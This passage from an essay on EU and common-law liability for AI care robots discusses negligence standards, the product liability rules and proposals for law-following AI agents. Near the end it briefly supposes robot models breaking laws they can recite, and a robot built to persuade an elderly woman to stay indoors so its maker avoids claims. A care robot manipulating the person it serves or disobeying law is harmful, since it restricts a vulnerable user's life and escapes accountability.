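The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea and instead asked for strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for those who operate high-risk AI systems. The Commission did not propose that either. In 2022 it proposed the new product liability rules and a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

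The withdrawal affects the woman if the robot was sound but the care agency set it up carelessly. She would then have to prove the agency's negligence under ordinary national law, without the help that product liability claimants receive.

In October 2026, the Parliament split over whether to revive such rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also called the Act sufficient.

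The new Product Liability Directive already treats a dangerous robot much like a dangerous charger, which weakens the comparison with the charger. But Kokalari's reply addresses only part of the complaint, since a fine under the AI Act would not pay for anyone's hip operation. Van Sparrentak makes a better argument in asking for liability to cover testing and development. The directive covers products that companies have placed on the market or put into service, so it may not help someone injured by a prototype during a test.

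### Judging what the machine did

None of these claims requires a robot to have judged anything, and negligence law does not depend on how good a human defendant's judgement is either. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, even if that judgement was poor. The court instead asked what a prudent person would have done.

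Ryan Abbott, a law professor, applied a similar test to machines in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). He worried that the law discourages automation even when it would prevent accidents, because a careful human driver usually pays nothing for a crash, while even a careful maker pays if its machine is defective. Once a maker has shown that its machine is safer than a person, Abbott would have the maker pay if the machine did worse than a reasonable person would have done. If machines became much safer than people, he would eventually judge people by the machines' standard.

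In the woman's case, the court would ask whether a competent carer would have backed out of the kitchen without looking. A competent carer probably would have looked, so the woman could win without evidence about the neural network. But if a careful carer might have bumped into her too, she would lose, even if the public expects better of a robot with sensors on every side. Abbott's test makes some claims easier to prove and rules out others. It resembles Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard, except that Abbott uses it to decide who pays.

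Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, of Yale Law School, argued for objective tests on different grounds in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on intentions, which they believe AI programs lack. They proposed judging the people and companies that use AI by objective standards, so that nobody can reduce their duty of care by replacing a human worker with a machine.

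That risk is realistic for a care agency. If one of its employees carelessly knocks the woman over while working, the agency normally has to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A robot is not an employee, so an agency that replaces the carer with a robot might owe her nothing as long as it chose and maintained the robot carefully. Holding the agency to the same standard for robots as for employees would close this gap without anyone having to decide what the robot was thinking.

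Asaro, a philosopher of technology, doubted that traditional liability would work for machines like this, for two reasons. A system that keeps learning after its release may do things its designers could not foresee, perhaps even in principle. It can also cause harm without being legally responsible for it. When a hammer causes harm, its user can usually be blamed, but an autonomous machine may have no user in that sense. He compared the problem to the liability of parents, who may be liable for a small child but usually not for an adult son or daughter, because an adult has learned enough about the world to be responsible for their own actions.

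The comparison shows why courts should be slow to release robot makers from liability. An adult son can be sued, earn money and pay damages. If a maker stops being liable because its robot has learned too much, the victim has nobody left to sue. Asaro accepted that unpredictability alone need not rule out liability, because the law could hold whoever introduced the unpredictability responsible. The EU has now largely done this for physical injuries.

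His concern about responsibility remains, because having to pay for harm is different from having done wrong. Under an objective test, a company might have to pay even if no designer, manager or owner made a bad decision. That is tolerable for deciding who bears the cost of a broken hip. Sending an engineer to prison on that basis would be much harder to justify, since serious crimes usually require intention, recklessness or gross negligence.

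Asaro also warned that strict liability could slow the adoption of useful robots or bankrupt their makers. Whether it would depends on the size and predictability of the risk. If 10,000 home robots cause ten injuries a year and each injury costs €60,000, the total is €600,000, or €60 per robot, which a manufacturer could add to the price. If nobody can tell whether there will be ten injuries or a thousand, insurers may refuse to cover the robots or charge far more.

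### What the robot can act on beforehand

A court can take months to decide that the robot should have stopped, but the robot had perhaps half a second to make that decision. Neither "provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect" nor "do not let her come to harm" helps it decide in that time.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders to break them, at least where the stakes are high. They suggested that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Such a robot could estimate how a court would rule, because its model was trained on statutes and judgments.

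This could work well if a relative tells the robot to lock a competent woman in her house, because the robot has time to consider the instruction and the law is fairly clear. It would work less well for open-ended legal standards, because courts have decided hardly any cases about care robots, which leaves a model little to predict from. The law also permits a good deal of harm, so a robot that obeyed it could still let people come to harm. And given how models behaved when they controlled robot arms, a robot that could recite the law might still break it.

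Somebody has to set limits in advance on how a robot steps backwards in a hallway. The maker's engineers might cap the reversing speed, require a clear view behind the robot, and make it stop if anything comes within a metre. They would be guessing what a court will consider safe enough. Following a technical standard helps but does not guarantee that the court will agree.

Court decisions can improve these guesses over time. The new EU directive requires member states to publish final judgments from appeal courts in cases brought under it, and the Commission must put them in a public database. But if a court finds one robot defective, engineers still won't know how fast the next one is allowed to reverse.

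Judges who try to set more precise rules can get them wrong. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the court limited that rule. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat.

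The threat of liability gives makers a reason to choose good limits. Suppose a rear sensor would cost €40 a year per robot, or €400,000 for all 10,000, and would prevent eight of the ten injuries. If the maker pays for every injury, the sensor saves it €480,000, which is more than the sensor costs. If only one victim in three wins compensation, the sensor saves it €160,000, and a company that cares only about money will leave it out. Court rules about disclosure and presumptions can therefore affect how engineers design a robot. Kolsrud told KYMA that companies facing large losses "have to fix it", but this is true only if the losses exceed the cost of the repair and the company expects to pay them.

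Insurers can strengthen the incentive because they can refuse to cover robots without a rear sensor and collect data from many manufacturers. But an insurance requirement helps only up to the sum insured. Kolsrud put Arizona's requirement for delivery robots at $100,000 each, which might cover little of the cost of a lifelong spinal injury.

Liability gives makers much less reason to prevent harms that victims cannot claim for, and it may even encourage some of those harms. If a company sells a robot specifically to prevent falls and the woman falls on the icy hill and breaks her hip, the company may have to pay, because courts applying the new directive must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If the robot persuades her to stay indoors for a year, the company will probably pay nothing unless her health suffers. A company that wants to avoid claims would therefore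 prefer a robot that discourages her from going for walks.

National law might give her a claim if the robot locked the door, since confining a competent adult can be unlawful even if it does not injure her. It is unlikely to give her one for a year of advice against going out. Legislators could create such a claim, but a court would then have to compare her year with the one she would have had without the advice. Legislators could more easily require the maker to record how often the robot gives this advice, and to share the record with her and whoever reviews her care.
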